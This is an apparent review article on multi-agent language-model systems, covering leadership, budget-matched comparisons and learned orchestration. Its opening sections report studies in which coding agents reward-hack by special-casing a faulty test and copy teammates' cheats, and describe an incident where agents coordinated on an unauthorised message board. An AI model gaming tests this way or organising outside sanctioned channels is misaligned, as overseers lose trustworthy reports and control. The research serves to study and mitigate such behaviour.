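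Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, so correct code always failed. Agents had instructions not to tailor their code to the tests, and to write "ABORT" and explain if they couldn't complete the task. One way to cheat was to write code that recognised the faulty test and returned the wrong answer needed to pass it. This is a form of reward hacking, which means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

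Vaid found that 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions. Software labelled a submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

In the first round, when the record was still empty and agents had no example to follow, 33% of team members cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team's instructions explaining that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When agents working alone were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members who had an empty record and weren't given it.

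Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, but the pattern held for some others. A single accepted cheat in the record raised cheating from 9% to 86% with gpt-4.1 and from 17% to 58% with gpt-5.6-terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 trials where it could see an accepted cheat.

Other models from the same company may behave differently. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) also found that cheating passes between agents, even from small open models to stronger commercial ones. Vaid notes that the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 in those experiments.

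### Why rejecting the cheat gave little protection

Other agents can infer from the label on a cheat in the record whether cheating is allowed, and they can learn from its code how to do it. Rejecting the cheat changes the label but leaves the code visible. Since every correct solution fails the faulty test, that code may be the only passing example an agent has seen.

In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheats (34%) also cheated. In another, agents read in an added line that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance and penalised the cheater, but this reduced copying only from 96% to 68%.

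However, agents copied the same cheat far more often when it was labelled accepted in the record than when it was labelled rejected or had no label. Seeing the cheat and seeing it accepted therefore both seem to encourage copying. Vaid did not test the obvious remedy of removing rejected code from the record so that other agents cannot copy it.

Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came in time. When a teammate posted a warning that named the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat. When the same warning came after the cheat had been accepted into the record, 82% cheated. In an experiment with one cheater among six teammates, 61 of 80 agents cheated when there was no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

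The warning's position also mattered. When an honest agent put a note in the record above its own code, the note had almost no effect. A designer who gives agents a shared code store should therefore give them a separate place for warnings. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, so that a cheat aimed at the visible tests never gets the label.

### From neighbour to neighbour

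Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the latest unlabelled code from six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later when the honest agents stayed silent, but it stayed at 12% when planted honest agents posted warnings.

Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Vaid controlled only where the cheating started, so this comparison alone can't prove that agents copied their neighbours. In the smaller experiments, only the record changed, which makes copying the likely explanation.

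Cheating could also carry over to a new task. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, even though the new record was empty, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate fell to 39%, so starting a new conversation for each task may prevent much of the carry-over. In the networks, where no cheat had been labelled "accepted", all 3,055 agents followed the rule on their second problem.

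The rates are probably lower in ordinary work, because Vaid's tasks gave agents no honest way to pass. But some real projects also have faulty tests, and an open channel lets one agent's response to them reach the whole team.

Central control doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Hu and colleagues found that reward hacking can send new tasks to the agents that cheat. An orchestrator that uses past scores to allocate tasks could therefore assign those agents more work.

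### Too many messages and too many orders

The early case for a leader came from *Embodied LLM Agents Learn to Cooperate in Organized Teams*, in which agents did chores in a simulated household. These included tasks such as preparing afternoon tea, where the agents had to find chocolate, juice and wine and carry them to the coffee table. The researchers observed that models report too much and obey any instruction, and attributed both to training models to follow human preferences.

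Without a leader, agents repeated each other's messages and gave conflicting orders. For example, one agent told a teammate to check the bathroom cabinet while another told the same teammate to check the kitchen. In about half of all messages, agents tried to direct or correct others or asked them for help, while in fewer than a tenth they asked for guidance.

The researchers then tried several kinds of leadership. The table shows the average number of steps a team needed and, in brackets, how many tokens it used for messages per step.

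| Team | No leader | Appointed leader | Appointed leader whom others may correct | Elected leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4 agents | 57.8 (67) | 54.7 (55) | 50.7 (63) | 49.2 (135) |
| Three GPT-3.5 agents | 103.0 (54) | 92.9 (60) | 94.2 (61) | – |
| GPT-4 leading two GPT-3.5 agents | 81.1 (54) | 73.3 (56) | 85.7 (62) | – |

Appointing a leader reduced the number of steps by 5% to 10%, although the paper's introduction reports an improvement of "up to 30%". Only the GPT-3.5 result was statistically significant, and again only if one assumes beforehand that a leader can't make the team slower. The gain for GPT-4, the stronger model, could easily be due to chance.

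Electing a leader about every nine steps saved another 10%, but the team's messages took about 2.5 times as many tokens per step. The agents voted carelessly. They usually nominated someone else, and one backed a teammate for being the first to suggest a search plan, although that teammate had suggested nothing. The GPT-3.5 agents ignored the request to hold an election. Three people who took turns leading GPT-4 agents did better than a GPT-4 leader on both time and messages.

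One of the structures that models proposed in this study had a central coordinator, a worker that reported only when it finished or had a problem, and a helper that avoided repeated questions. These rules addressed over-reporting. For the GPT-4 team, a revised structure reduced both steps and messages, though the reduction in steps was not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.06). The advantage of changing leaders over a fixed leader came mainly from the three harder of six new chores, and each chore had only two runs.

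### Leaders in later experiments

Later tests give less reason to appoint a leader when a team's task is answering questions. In *Can Lessons From Human Teams Be Applied to Multi-Agent Systems?*, Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2025) compared flat teams with teams whose leader gave instructions and made the final decision. They used four small models on four tests of common sense and social judgement. Flat teams scored higher in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and test. The paper reports an average lead of 5.3 points, though its table of scores implies about 8.

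The leader could overrule everyone else, whereas the flat teams voted. So the result may mainly show that several small models make fewer mistakes together than one does alone.

*Leadership as Coordination Control* (Kwak, 2026) tested larger models and separated the leader's decisions from the voting. Three agents answered each question independently, and a fixed rule then determined whether they would revise, explore alternatives or stop. The rules represented three leadership styles. One enforced a standard, one set a shared goal and assigned different lines of inquiry, and one reopened the discussion when the agents disagreed.

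Only two of the 36 combinations of style, model and task did significantly better than a simple vote on the agents' first answers, and both involved Llama 4 Scout judging social situations. Reopening the discussion raised its accuracy to 51.3%, compared with 43.3% for discussion without a leader.

Kwak concludes that a leader helps only when the first majority is often wrong, the team can find the right answer, and ordinary discussion doesn't already find it. The results fit this conclusion, but only one pairing of model and task met all three conditions, so the claim that a leader helps when they are met needs more evidence.

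Training may make a leader more useful. In *How to Train a Leader* (2025), a team with a trained leader did better than each of its members and the untrained leader in nearly all categories. The trained leader did well even when only a few agents had the right answer, which is when voting or averaging is most likely to discard it.

A leader can get agents to comply without getting them to reconsider. Newer models still tend to obey, as the writer's cautious revisions showed in the laptop experiment by Agachan and colleagues.

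### When the group needs restraint

Leaders made a much larger difference where agents had a reason to act selfishly. Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, simulated groups of agents that harvest from a shared stock. The stock partly grows back after each round, but the game ends early if the group takes too much. Candidates with personalities ranging from altruistic to competitive proposed policies, and the other agents voted for one each round.

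Eight GPT-4o agents lasted an average of 1.9 of the six rounds without a leader, 3.8 with a fixed leader and 4.5 with elected leaders. Across all three models tested, elected leadership raised the total harvest by 55.4% and survival time by 128.6% over groups with no leader.

Electing a leader worked better than fixing one largely because it avoided bad leaders. GPT-4o groups with a fixed competitive leader lasted only 1.1 rounds, less than groups with no leader. Those with a fixed leader who cared about the group lasted 5.8, longer than the average elected group. An election is therefore most useful when the designer doesn't know which agent would lead well.

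Leaders in this simulation also proposed a harvesting policy and reported what everyone had taken. Some of the benefit may come from the policy and the reports rather than from the leader's authority, and a designer could provide both without appointing a leader.

A leader can also make a group more effective at something it shouldn't be doing. Pappu and colleagues recount that, in the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, one agent on the unauthorised message board issued hundreds of assignments. It also appointed recruiters to find agents who would risk failing their own tasks to gather information for the group.

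## Does a team do better than one agent with the same budget?

A team of agents is worth using only if it beats one agent given the same amount of computation for the whole task. This is harder than beating a single quick attempt, because one agent also gives better answers when it reasons for longer or makes repeated attempts. In most experiments with roughly equal budgets, the team matches the single agent or does worse. Teams do best on work that splits into separate parts, such as researching a company from several kinds of document.

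### One agent against four kinds of team

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with teams that had four different structures. The first version covered 180 configurations and the 2026 revision covers 260, each combining a model, a set of tasks and a way of organising the agents. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the strongest were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Every system had the same task prompts and tools.

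| Topology | Who exchanges messages | How the team reaches a result |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Three agents report to an aggregator but not to each other | The aggregator joins their outputs without comparing them |
| Centralised | An orchestrator and each of three workers | The orchestrator reviews and combines the work over up to five rounds |
| Decentralised | Three agents, all with one another | The agents debate for three rounds and look for a consensus |
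| Hybrid | An orchestrator and its workers, with some messages between workers | The orchestrator combines the work |

The independent team is weaker than it needs to be, because its aggregator neither votes nor picks the best answer. Its results are therefore poor evidence of how well the common method of asking a model the same question several times and taking the most frequent answer works.

### Was the budget really the same?

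Kim and colleagues write that every system had the same reasoning budget, an average of 4,800 tokens per attempt. They also report a coordination overhead of 58% for independent teams, 263% for decentralised, 285% for centralised and 515% for hybrid ones. The two statements seem to contradict each other, but the overheads match the number of turns. A single agent took 7.2 turns on average and a hybrid team took 44.3:

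(44.3 − 7.2) / 7.2 ≈ 5.15, or 515%

On the same budget of 4,800 reasoning tokens, the hybrid team can take six times as many turns as the single agent, but it has only about 110 tokens for each turn, compared with about 670 for the single agent. This is one way coordination can hurt, since the agents have less room to think between messages.

Other figures suggest that the teams used more computation in total. The single agent scored 67.7 on a measure of success per 1,000 tokens and the hybrid team scored 13.6, although their success rates were almost equal (46.6% and 45.2%). If both had used the same number of tokens, these scores would be almost equal too. Perhaps the matching covered the tokens agents spent on reasoning but not the messages they had to read.

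The step limits are also inconsistent. Kim and colleagues say they matched the maximum number of steps, but they list a limit of 10 for the single agent, while a centralised team's three workers could each take three steps in each of five rounds, or 45 in total.

*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) classes these budgets as only approximately matched and proposes a rule for interpreting unequal comparisons. A team's gain counts as a benefit of coordination only if the single agent had at least as many resources as the team. If the single agent did at least as well with no more resources, coordination brought no benefit. By this rule, Kim and colleagues' evidence is stronger where teams lost than where they won.

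### Where the teams won and lost

The table shows the single agent's average success rate on each set of tasks, and how much higher or lower the best and worst teams scored.

| Tasks | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | Centralised, +80.8% | Independent, +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | Decentralised, +9.2% | Independent, −35% |
| Office work | 62.9% | Decentralised, +5.6% | Independent, −11% |
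| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | Independent, +1.7% | Centralised, −19.2% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | Hybrid, −2.1% | Independent, −14.9% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | Hybrid, −39.1% | Independent, −70.0% |

These are relative changes, which look larger than the absolute differences. The 80.8% gain in finance is a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%, or 28 percentage points, and the 9.2% gain in web research is three points. Across all tasks and teams, the average change was −0.3%.

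The financial questions would take a human expert 15 to 30 minutes each. In one example, the single agent searched for news of a merger, then looked at company filings, and spent its remaining turns following up what it had found. A centralised team gave the news and regulation to one worker, the filings to a second and the effect on the company's operations to a third. No worker had to wait for another's results, and the orchestrator combined all three sets of results at the end.

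Most of that gain didn't require coordination. Independent agents, which never communicated, raised the success rate by about 20 points, and adding an orchestrator raised it by another eight. The single agent may also have run short of steps, since its limit was 10 and in the example it had used seven without covering enough of the task. A single agent with 45 steps would have been a fairer comparison.

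### Why splitting a crafting task hurts

In PlanCraft, the Minecraft test, an agent must make an item from the materials it has. The single agent made a diorite wall in three turns. It looked up the recipe (six blocks of diorite in a two-by-three pattern), moved the blocks onto the crafting grid and crafted the wall.

A centralised team split the same job into three assignments. One agent researched the recipe, although looking it up takes a single instant step. Another checked the inventory, which every agent could already see. Only the third changed the state of the game, and it had to fit its work around messages from the others. The team used part of its budget to describe things that a single agent would have looked at directly.

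Longer recipes create a further problem, because each step changes the materials available for the next. For example, a wooden pickaxe needs planks and sticks, and the sticks are themselves made from planks. Two workers that start at the same time could both plan to use the same planks. They can avoid this by waiting for each other, but then they no longer save time.

The finance and crafting examples differ in how much one part of the work depends on another, but not much in difficulty. Kim and colleagues gave financial analysis and Minecraft planning almost the same complexity score (0.407 and 0.419 out of 1), yet teams had their largest gains in financial analysis and their largest losses in Minecraft planning.

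### Two meanings of "error amplification"

A simple way to compare reliability is to divide the team's failure rate by the single agent's. If *P* is the share of tasks a system completes, its failure rate is 1 − *P*. For a centralised team in finance, the ratio is

(1 − 0.631) / (1 − 0.349) = 0.369 / 0.651 ≈ 0.57

so the team failed on 43% fewer tasks than the single agent. For independent agents in Minecraft, it is

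(1 − 0.170) / (1 − 0.568) = 0.830 / 0.432 ≈ 1.92

so they failed almost twice as often.

The study's better-known figures are much higher, with independent agents amplifying errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. In the blog post *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, Kim and Liu (2026) describe these as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result, and present the difference as a safety advantage of having an orchestrator.

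On average, independent agents failed 1.18 times as often as the single agent, and centralised teams failed 1.01 times as often. The figure of 17 for independent agents can't be a ratio of failure rates, because the single agent failed on an average of 53.4% of tasks, so even a team that failed every time would have a ratio of only 1.87.

According to the revised paper, 17.2 and 4.4 are estimates of the extra work caused by coordination failures, based on an analysis of the tokens in the agents' records. It is hard to see how this applies to independent agents, which don't coordinate and so had no coordination failures by the paper's own count. Each topology has one value for all six sets of tasks. Once Kim and colleagues took other factors into account, the figure had no clear relationship with success (*p* = 0.658), so it is a poor basis for estimating how often a team will fail.

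Counts of particular errors, which Kim and colleagues based on the failure list by Cemri and colleagues, are easier to interpret. Single agents overlooked information they had already found at rates of 15.8% to 25.2%, compared with 8.3% for centralised teams, so an orchestrator may well catch omissions. Coordination failures, such as misread messages, occurred at a rate of 1.8% in centralised teams and 12.4% in hybrid teams, which have an orchestrator but also let workers message each other. Those extra messages seem to have caused more confusion than they prevented.

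### Is there a ceiling at 45%?

Kim and colleagues conclude that extra agents stop helping once a single agent can complete about 45% of the tasks. A team has less room to improve on a capable agent, while the overhead of coordination stays the same.

The 45% comes from a regression, a formula fitted to the results of all 260 configurations. In simplified form, the effect of adding agents is

0.040 − 0.236 × *B*

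where *B* is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations above or below the average. The effect is zero when *B* is 0.040 / 0.236, or 0.17, which Kim and colleagues convert to a success rate of roughly 45%.

Both numbers in the formula are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the first runs from −0.074 to 0.155, and that uncertainty alone could put the ceiling anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it.

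The evidence for a ceiling is the second number, −0.236. It is not statistically significant after a correction for the similarity of results from the same benchmark (*p* = 0.105). Without that correction, it is significant (*p* = 0.004), but this treats the 260 configurations as independent when they come from only six benchmarks.

Kim and colleagues still call the ceiling their most robust finding, citing a *p*-value of 0.004 that survived the correction. That value is for a different part of the formula, which shows only that systems score higher on tasks that a single agent does well. Another part that survived (*p* = 0.030) does point towards a ceiling, but it depends on the doubtful error-amplification figures.

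### Checking the rule on 20 tasks

In a separate check on software repair and command-line tasks, the rule correctly predicted whether the best team would beat the single agent for 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. The exception was GPT-5 on software repair, where the single agent scored 65% and the best team 70%.

Each score in this check came from only 20 tasks, because the tests were expensive to run. One task changes a score by five points, and the margin of error is about 20 points in either direction. In five of the 15 correct predictions, the scores of the best team and the single agent were one task apart.

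Comparing one agent with the best of four teams also favours the teams, which have four chances to get a lucky result. The rule predicted a gain for nine of the 16 combinations, and the best team beat the single agent in all nine. Averaging the four teams instead removes the gain in three of the nine. For strong models, the cases in which even the best team lost are more convincing, because the comparison favoured the teams.

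Luck can also create an apparent ceiling. Suppose an agent and a team can both complete half of all tasks in the long run, but the agent happens to complete only seven of the 20 in the test. The team will probably score higher, so teamwork will seem to help a weak agent. If the agent happens to complete 13, the team will probably score lower, so teamwork will seem to hurt a strong one. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026), a later test of the rule, avoided this problem by measuring each model's ability on different tasks from those used to measure the team's gain.

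There is still a good reason to expect some kind of ceiling. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi derives it with the same arithmetic that applies to an agent testing code. If a round of discussion corrects a share *r* of wrong answers and spoils a share *b* of right ones, it improves accuracy only while accuracy is below

*r* / (*r* + *b*)

The ceiling is 60% when *r* is 30% and *b* is 20%, and 25% when *r* is 10% and *b* is 30%. How often agents recognise a right answer varies with the task and the model, so the ceiling should vary too. Kim and colleagues offer their 45% only as a practical rule for choosing a system.

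### Can a formula choose the best team?

Kim and colleagues' formula explains 37.3% of the variation in success among configurations not used to fit it (*R*² = 0.373). A much simpler formula that uses only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36.0%, so detailed measurements of coordination, such as message density and duplicated work, added little predictive accuracy.

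The formula is better at ranking the options than at predicting scores. It picked the best of the five systems for 87% of the left-out configurations, compared with 20% for a random choice and 54% for a formula based only on the model's ability. However, the left-out configurations came from the same benchmarks used to fit the formula. A company usually has a new kind of task, and the 87% may not hold there.

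Using new models was enough to make the formula's predictions wrong. Kim and colleagues tried it on web research with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, and each time it wrongly predicted that the hybrid team would do best. With GPT-5.2, the centralised and decentralised teams both scored 48%, a single agent 45% and the hybrid team 39%.

A company would learn more by running one agent and one or two teams on its own tasks. Twenty tasks are too few to compare them unless the difference is very large. With a success rate near 50%, the margin of error is about 22 percentage points for 20 tasks and 10 for 100.

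### Tests with newer models

The three models that showed the formula's weakness still benefited from teams. The best team raised the score from 36% to 50% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 34% to 48% for Gemini 3 Flash, but only from 45% to 48% for GPT-5.2. This fits the idea that stronger agents gain less, though these models date from late 2025 and the test covers one kind of task.

Yang and Shi tested the 45% rule on customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. They ran about 7,950 conversations with six small or medium-sized models, including Gemini 3 Flash and two versions of Qwen3.5. Another model played the customer. The team had an orchestrator that talked to the customer, a second agent that read and changed the company's records, and a third that advised on company policy.

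In this setting, a single agent read 57 tokens for every token it wrote. Matching total tokens would have penalised the team mainly for reading the same instructions several times. Yang and Shi therefore limited the tokens the team could write, and based the limit on what the single agent used.

On average, the team scored 28 points lower than the single agent. It did worse in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and company that passed the researchers' checks, and tied in the other. The rule predicted that the team would help in two combinations, but the team scored 13 and 22 points lower in those. With no token limit, the team at best matched the single agent, while using 5.5 times as many tokens.

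Part of the loss may come from a flaw in this particular team. Its orchestrator made plans without seeing the descriptions of the tools, and when the records agent was told to change a record, it followed the order exactly only about a quarter of the time. Yang and Shi prepared a fix but didn't run the full experiment with it. Using a different model to simulate the customer turned the one tie into a 10-point win for the team. The experiment couldn't show whether the team's disadvantage grows as the single agent becomes more capable.

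Some newer models have gained from teamwork far above the supposed ceiling. According to *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8% working alone and 91.9% in its multi-agent mode on a newer version of the command-line tests, which cut its failures by more than a quarter. OpenAI had trained the model for multi-agent work, so such training may raise the point at which coordination stops helping.

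*DrugCoding* (2026) compared single-agent and multi-agent versions of a programming system for drug discovery. Across seven model configurations, the average score was 96.79% with a single agent and 97.35% with multiple agents. GPT-5.6 Sol again accounts for the average gain. It improved by 6.24 points, while the other six configurations got worse by an average of about 0.4 points. Such gains don't show whether one agent could have improved as much with the additional tokens.

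*MASTA* (2026) comes closer to a controlled test, and its team did better than the single agent. The task was to turn descriptions of security protocols into formal models and search them for weaknesses. A three-agent team and a general-purpose coding agent both used Qwen 3.5-plus, had the same skills and worked for at most one hour per protocol. The team scored 0.125 higher for correctness and 0.106 higher for completeness.

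The size of that lead is uncertain because the comparison used only 10 protocols. An hour of work can also involve very different numbers of tokens. The two systems handled mistakes differently too. The single agent followed a fixed sequence of four jobs and revised its own output when a job failed, whereas an arbiter in the team decided which agent should deal with a failure. The team's lead could therefore come from sending problems back to the right stage, which one agent could also learn to do.

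### A vote is a better baseline than one attempt

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined nine studies to see how teams compare with a single agent that gets several attempts. One of them, by Choi and colleagues, included debates among five agents. Averaged over 14 combinations of model and test, the results were:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 67.0% |
| Debate among five agents | 71.5% |
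| Majority vote on the five agents' first answers | 74.7% |

Debating lowered accuracy by about three points compared with a vote on the agents' initial answers, and it took more computation. Debate does look helpful when compared with a single attempt.

Results in the other studies were mostly similar. On average, teams scored 4.2 points lower than baselines that used several attempts or a similar budget. In 123 comparisons, a team beat a single agent that had one attempt, but in 53 of these the team tied or lost when the single agent could make several attempts.

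Five votes may still be too few to match the cost of a debate, because the agents also read each other's answers. If *K* agents talk for *T* rounds and read only the previous round's messages, the debate costs as much as

*KT* + (*T* − 1) × *K*(*K* − 1) × *r*

separate answers, where *r* is the model's reply as a share of all the tokens in one simple call. Five agents in two rounds make 10 calls. If the replies are as long as the prompts, *r* is one half and the debate costs as much as 20 answers. A fair comparison would therefore give the single agent 20 attempts. This baseline works best for questions with short answers, which software can easily count.

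### Equal amounts of thinking

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared one agent with five kinds of team on questions that require several connected facts. The single agent and each team had the same budget of thinking tokens, which a model uses to reason before it answers, but each team had to divide its budget among its members. The teams worked through steps in sequence, solved subtasks in parallel, took specialist roles, debated, or produced several answers for a judge to choose from.

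With 500 thinking tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0% and the best kind of team, debate, averaged 38.0%. With 100 tokens, debate averaged 37.0% and the single agent 29.0%, but that budget is too small for useful reasoning. At every larger budget, the single agent came first or was statistically tied with the best system. The four models date from 2025. With Gemini, a single call seemed to use much less of its budget than a team's several calls did, so the comparison may have favoured the teams.

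Tran and Kiela explain the result with a theorem from information theory. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything the single agent can read, and *M* the messages that a team writes from the same material. Then

*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*)

where *I* is mutual information, as in Riedl's guessing game. A summary cannot contain more information about the answer than the text it summarises, and it may leave something out. An ideal reader with the full text would therefore do at least as well as one with only the messages.

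Unlike an ideal reader, a real model can miss a fact in the middle of a long document or be distracted by irrelevant material. In those cases, a team may do better by having one agent pick out what matters. The theorem also doesn't apply when agents gather information that the single agent never sees, as when workers each search different financial sources. One agent could search all of them, though, if it had enough steps and enough room in its context window.

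### One agent in every role

A procedure can be useful even if dividing it among several agents isn't. One model can follow the same procedure by playing the analyst, programmer and tester in turn within a single conversation. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) tested this by adding each role's instructions to the end of the conversation when that role's turn came, so the model could still read everything that came earlier.

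Keeping the work in one conversation also saves computation. The model keeps a key-value cache of intermediate results for text it has already processed, so it has to process only the new text when the conversation continues. Agents with separate conversations often have to process the same task description and documents again.

The experiment ran two software-designed procedures, AFlow and OneFlow, with GPT-4o mini, each as a team and as a single agent. The table gives the averages over six tests of programming, mathematics and question answering, and the total cost of all six.

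| Procedure | Team's score | One agent's score | Team's cost | One agent's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFlow | 78.9 | 77.7 | $6.28 | $4.09 |
| OneFlow | 79.0 | 79.4 | $2.14 | $1.71 |

The single agent did about as well and cost 20% to 35% less, although AFlow lost 3.7 points on one set of questions. The savings are estimates that assume an ideal cache. In a direct speed test with Qwen-3 8B, a small open model, the single agent was slightly faster than the AFlow team, slightly slower than the OneFlow team, and more accurate than both.

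On these tests, any harm from letting the reviewer see the programmer's reasoning did not outweigh the advantages of a shared history. But the tests were short, and a conversation that includes every draft of a large program could exceed the context window.

Li (2026), in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, had GPT-4o mini play all the roles of a team in one reply. Each role became a skill, a short description of a job with instructions for doing it. For mathematics, one reply with three labelled parts replaced a team of three agents that broke down a problem, solved it and checked the answer.

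Accuracy fell from 94% to 92% in mathematics and rose from 84% to 88% on questions that combine several facts. Both versions scored 100% on programming, but that test checked only whether the code was valid Python, not whether it worked. On average, the single agent used 54% fewer tokens and took half as long.

Li sets three conditions for replacing a team with a single agent: the team's agents can work one after another, they all rely on the same shared history, and they use the same model. Dochkina's Sequential protocol comes close to meeting all three, so a single agent that takes on each role in turn would be a good baseline for it. Teams whose members have private information or must answer independently before a vote don't qualify.

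A team of different models can't be merged into one agent either, since no single model has all of their abilities. But mixing models doesn't reliably help. In Kim and colleagues' small test on web research, centralised teams that combined stronger and weaker models scored an average of 12.6 points below teams of only the stronger model. Decentralised mixed teams gained two points, mostly because of their stronger members.

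One agent can also have too many roles to choose from. Li tested collections of 5 to 200 skills. The model chose the right skill reliably until the collection reached a certain size, and then its accuracy dropped sharply. Similar skills caused more confusion than distinct ones. Sorting the skills into groups helped, because the model could first choose a group, such as programming or research, and then pick a skill from a much shorter list.

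## Can a system choose or learn its own organisation?

Software can choose a team's structure without relying on a person or a discussion among the agents. It can write new job descriptions for each task, learn from experience which agent to call next, or test many procedures and keep the best one. Such systems often score higher than the hand-designed teams they are compared with, at least on tasks that a program can grade. But a structure that works well with one model can fail badly with another, so a company may have to repeat the search when it changes its model.

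### Recruiting a team for each task

MetaGPT and ChatDev use the same roles for every project. *AgentVerse* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2023) instead has a "recruiter" agent read the goal and write descriptions of the experts needed. The experts discuss what to do and carry out their decision. An evaluator, which can be an agent or a person, then compares the result with the goal. If the result falls short, the evaluator sends comments to the recruiter, which can change the team before the next round.

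The designer still makes some of the decisions, including how the experts work together. For consulting tasks, the experts discuss as equals. For mathematics and software, one expert proposes a solution and the others review it.

With GPT-4, a single reasoning attempt solved 83.5% of HumanEval. The full cycle solved 87.2% with one recruited expert and 89.0% with several, a difference of only three of the 164 tasks. In mathematics, the group did slightly worse than the lone expert with both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. About a tenth of the GPT-3.5 group's errors occurred when an agent with the right answer accepted another agent's wrong criticism.

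The group did much better on ten tasks that each needed several tools, completing nine while an ordinary single agent completed three. In six of its seven failures, the single agent stopped before it had met all the requirements. An evaluator that sent the work back might have prevented this without a team. None of these comparisons included a team with fixed experts, so they don't show whether recruiting new experts for each task helped.

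### Generating a work process for each project

*Think-on-Process* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) keeps ChatDev's agent roles but lets a model choose the order of work. The model reads a request, such as one for a Tetris game, and descriptions of the available phases. It writes a sequence, such as design, then coding, then testing, and ChatDev carries it out. The sequence counts as a success if the resulting program compiles.

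In 1,000 attempts, the model produced 350 different sequences of phases. Some put testing before coding, and others included invented phases such as "UsernameSet". The researchers kept the sequences that succeeded at least 30% of the time and combined them into one flowchart using process mining, a technique that reconstructs a procedure from records of past work. They then gave the model a written description of the flowchart to guide it on later projects.

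With GPT-3.5, this guidance raised the success rate by an average of 32 percentage points. The rate rose from 30% to 67% for games and from 18% to 46% for educational software. With GPT-4, success rates were at most 56% in every category without the guidance and between 78% and 85% with it.

These results show that a model invents better processes when it can draw on experience, but not that an invented process beats a fixed one, because the model invented the process in both conditions. When ChatDev's developers tested the standard procedure with GPT-3.5, it produced running programs for 88% of requests, but they used a different version of the system. The filtering also removed much of the novelty, since the final flowchart contained the same 14 phases that the researchers had described to the model at the start.

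### Puppeteer: learning which agent to call next

Some of ChatDev's developers later replaced the fixed chain of meetings with a trained orchestrator, which they call a puppeteer (Dang, Qian and colleagues, 2025, *Multi-Agent Collaboration via Evolving Orchestration*). Each agent it directs combines a model, a way of reasoning and a set of tools. For example, one agent breaks problems down, another criticises answers, and a third ends the work.

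The puppeteer is a policy, meaning a rule that gives each agent a probability of acting next. At step *t*, it reads the task *q* and the state *S*ₜ, which contains the relevant results so far, and chooses an agent *a*ₜ:

*a*ₜ ~ π(*a* | *S*ₜ, *q*)

The chosen agent produces an output *o*ₜ, and the system uses it to update the state:

*S*ₜ₊₁ = Φ(*S*ₜ, *o*ₜ)

The policy then chooses again. On an arithmetic problem, it might call an agent that plans the calculation, then one that runs code, and then a critic if the result looks wrong. On an easier problem, it could stop after the first agent. By default, the team can follow up to three parallel paths of up to four steps each, and a majority vote combines the answers.

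Dang and colleagues trained the policy with REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning method. After a batch of tasks, the method adjusts the policy's parameters θ in the direction

∇*J*(θ) ≈ average of [∇ log π(*a*₁ | *S*₁) + … + ∇ log π(*a*ₜ | *S*ₜ)] × *R*

where *R* is the reward for a complete run. Choices from runs with a high reward become more likely. Every choice in a run gets the same credit, so the policy needs many runs to work out which choices helped.

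The reward depends on both the result and the cost. For the last step *T* and each earlier step *t*, it is

*R*_T = *r* − λ*C*_T

*R*ₜ = γ*R*ₜ₊₁ − λ*C*ₜ

*C*ₜ = *F* × log(1 + *t*/φ)

A correct answer gives *r* = 1 and a wrong one *r* = 0, while open-ended work gets a score in between. *F* measures the computation used in a step, and φ is the maximum number of steps. The same computation is penalised more later in the run. The designer sets the weight of this penalty, λ, here 0.1. The discount γ, here 0.99, makes later rewards count slightly less.

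### What the puppeteer learned

The researchers tested teams of large and small models on difficult arithmetic, academic questions, software development and a writing exercise. The table gives the average scores out of 1.

| Team | Early in training | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| Several large models | 0.689 | 0.773 |
| One large model in every role | 0.667 | 0.745 |
| Several small models | 0.627 | 0.632 |
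| One small model in every role | 0.507 | 0.615 |

The large model in the second row, Llama-3.1-405B, averaged 0.578 when it answered directly. About 70% of the team's lead over it came from arithmetic, where the score rose from 0.135 to 0.610. The same model reached 0.525 by revising its own answers, so much of that gain didn't require a team. On the academic questions, the trained team and the model alone both scored 0.760.

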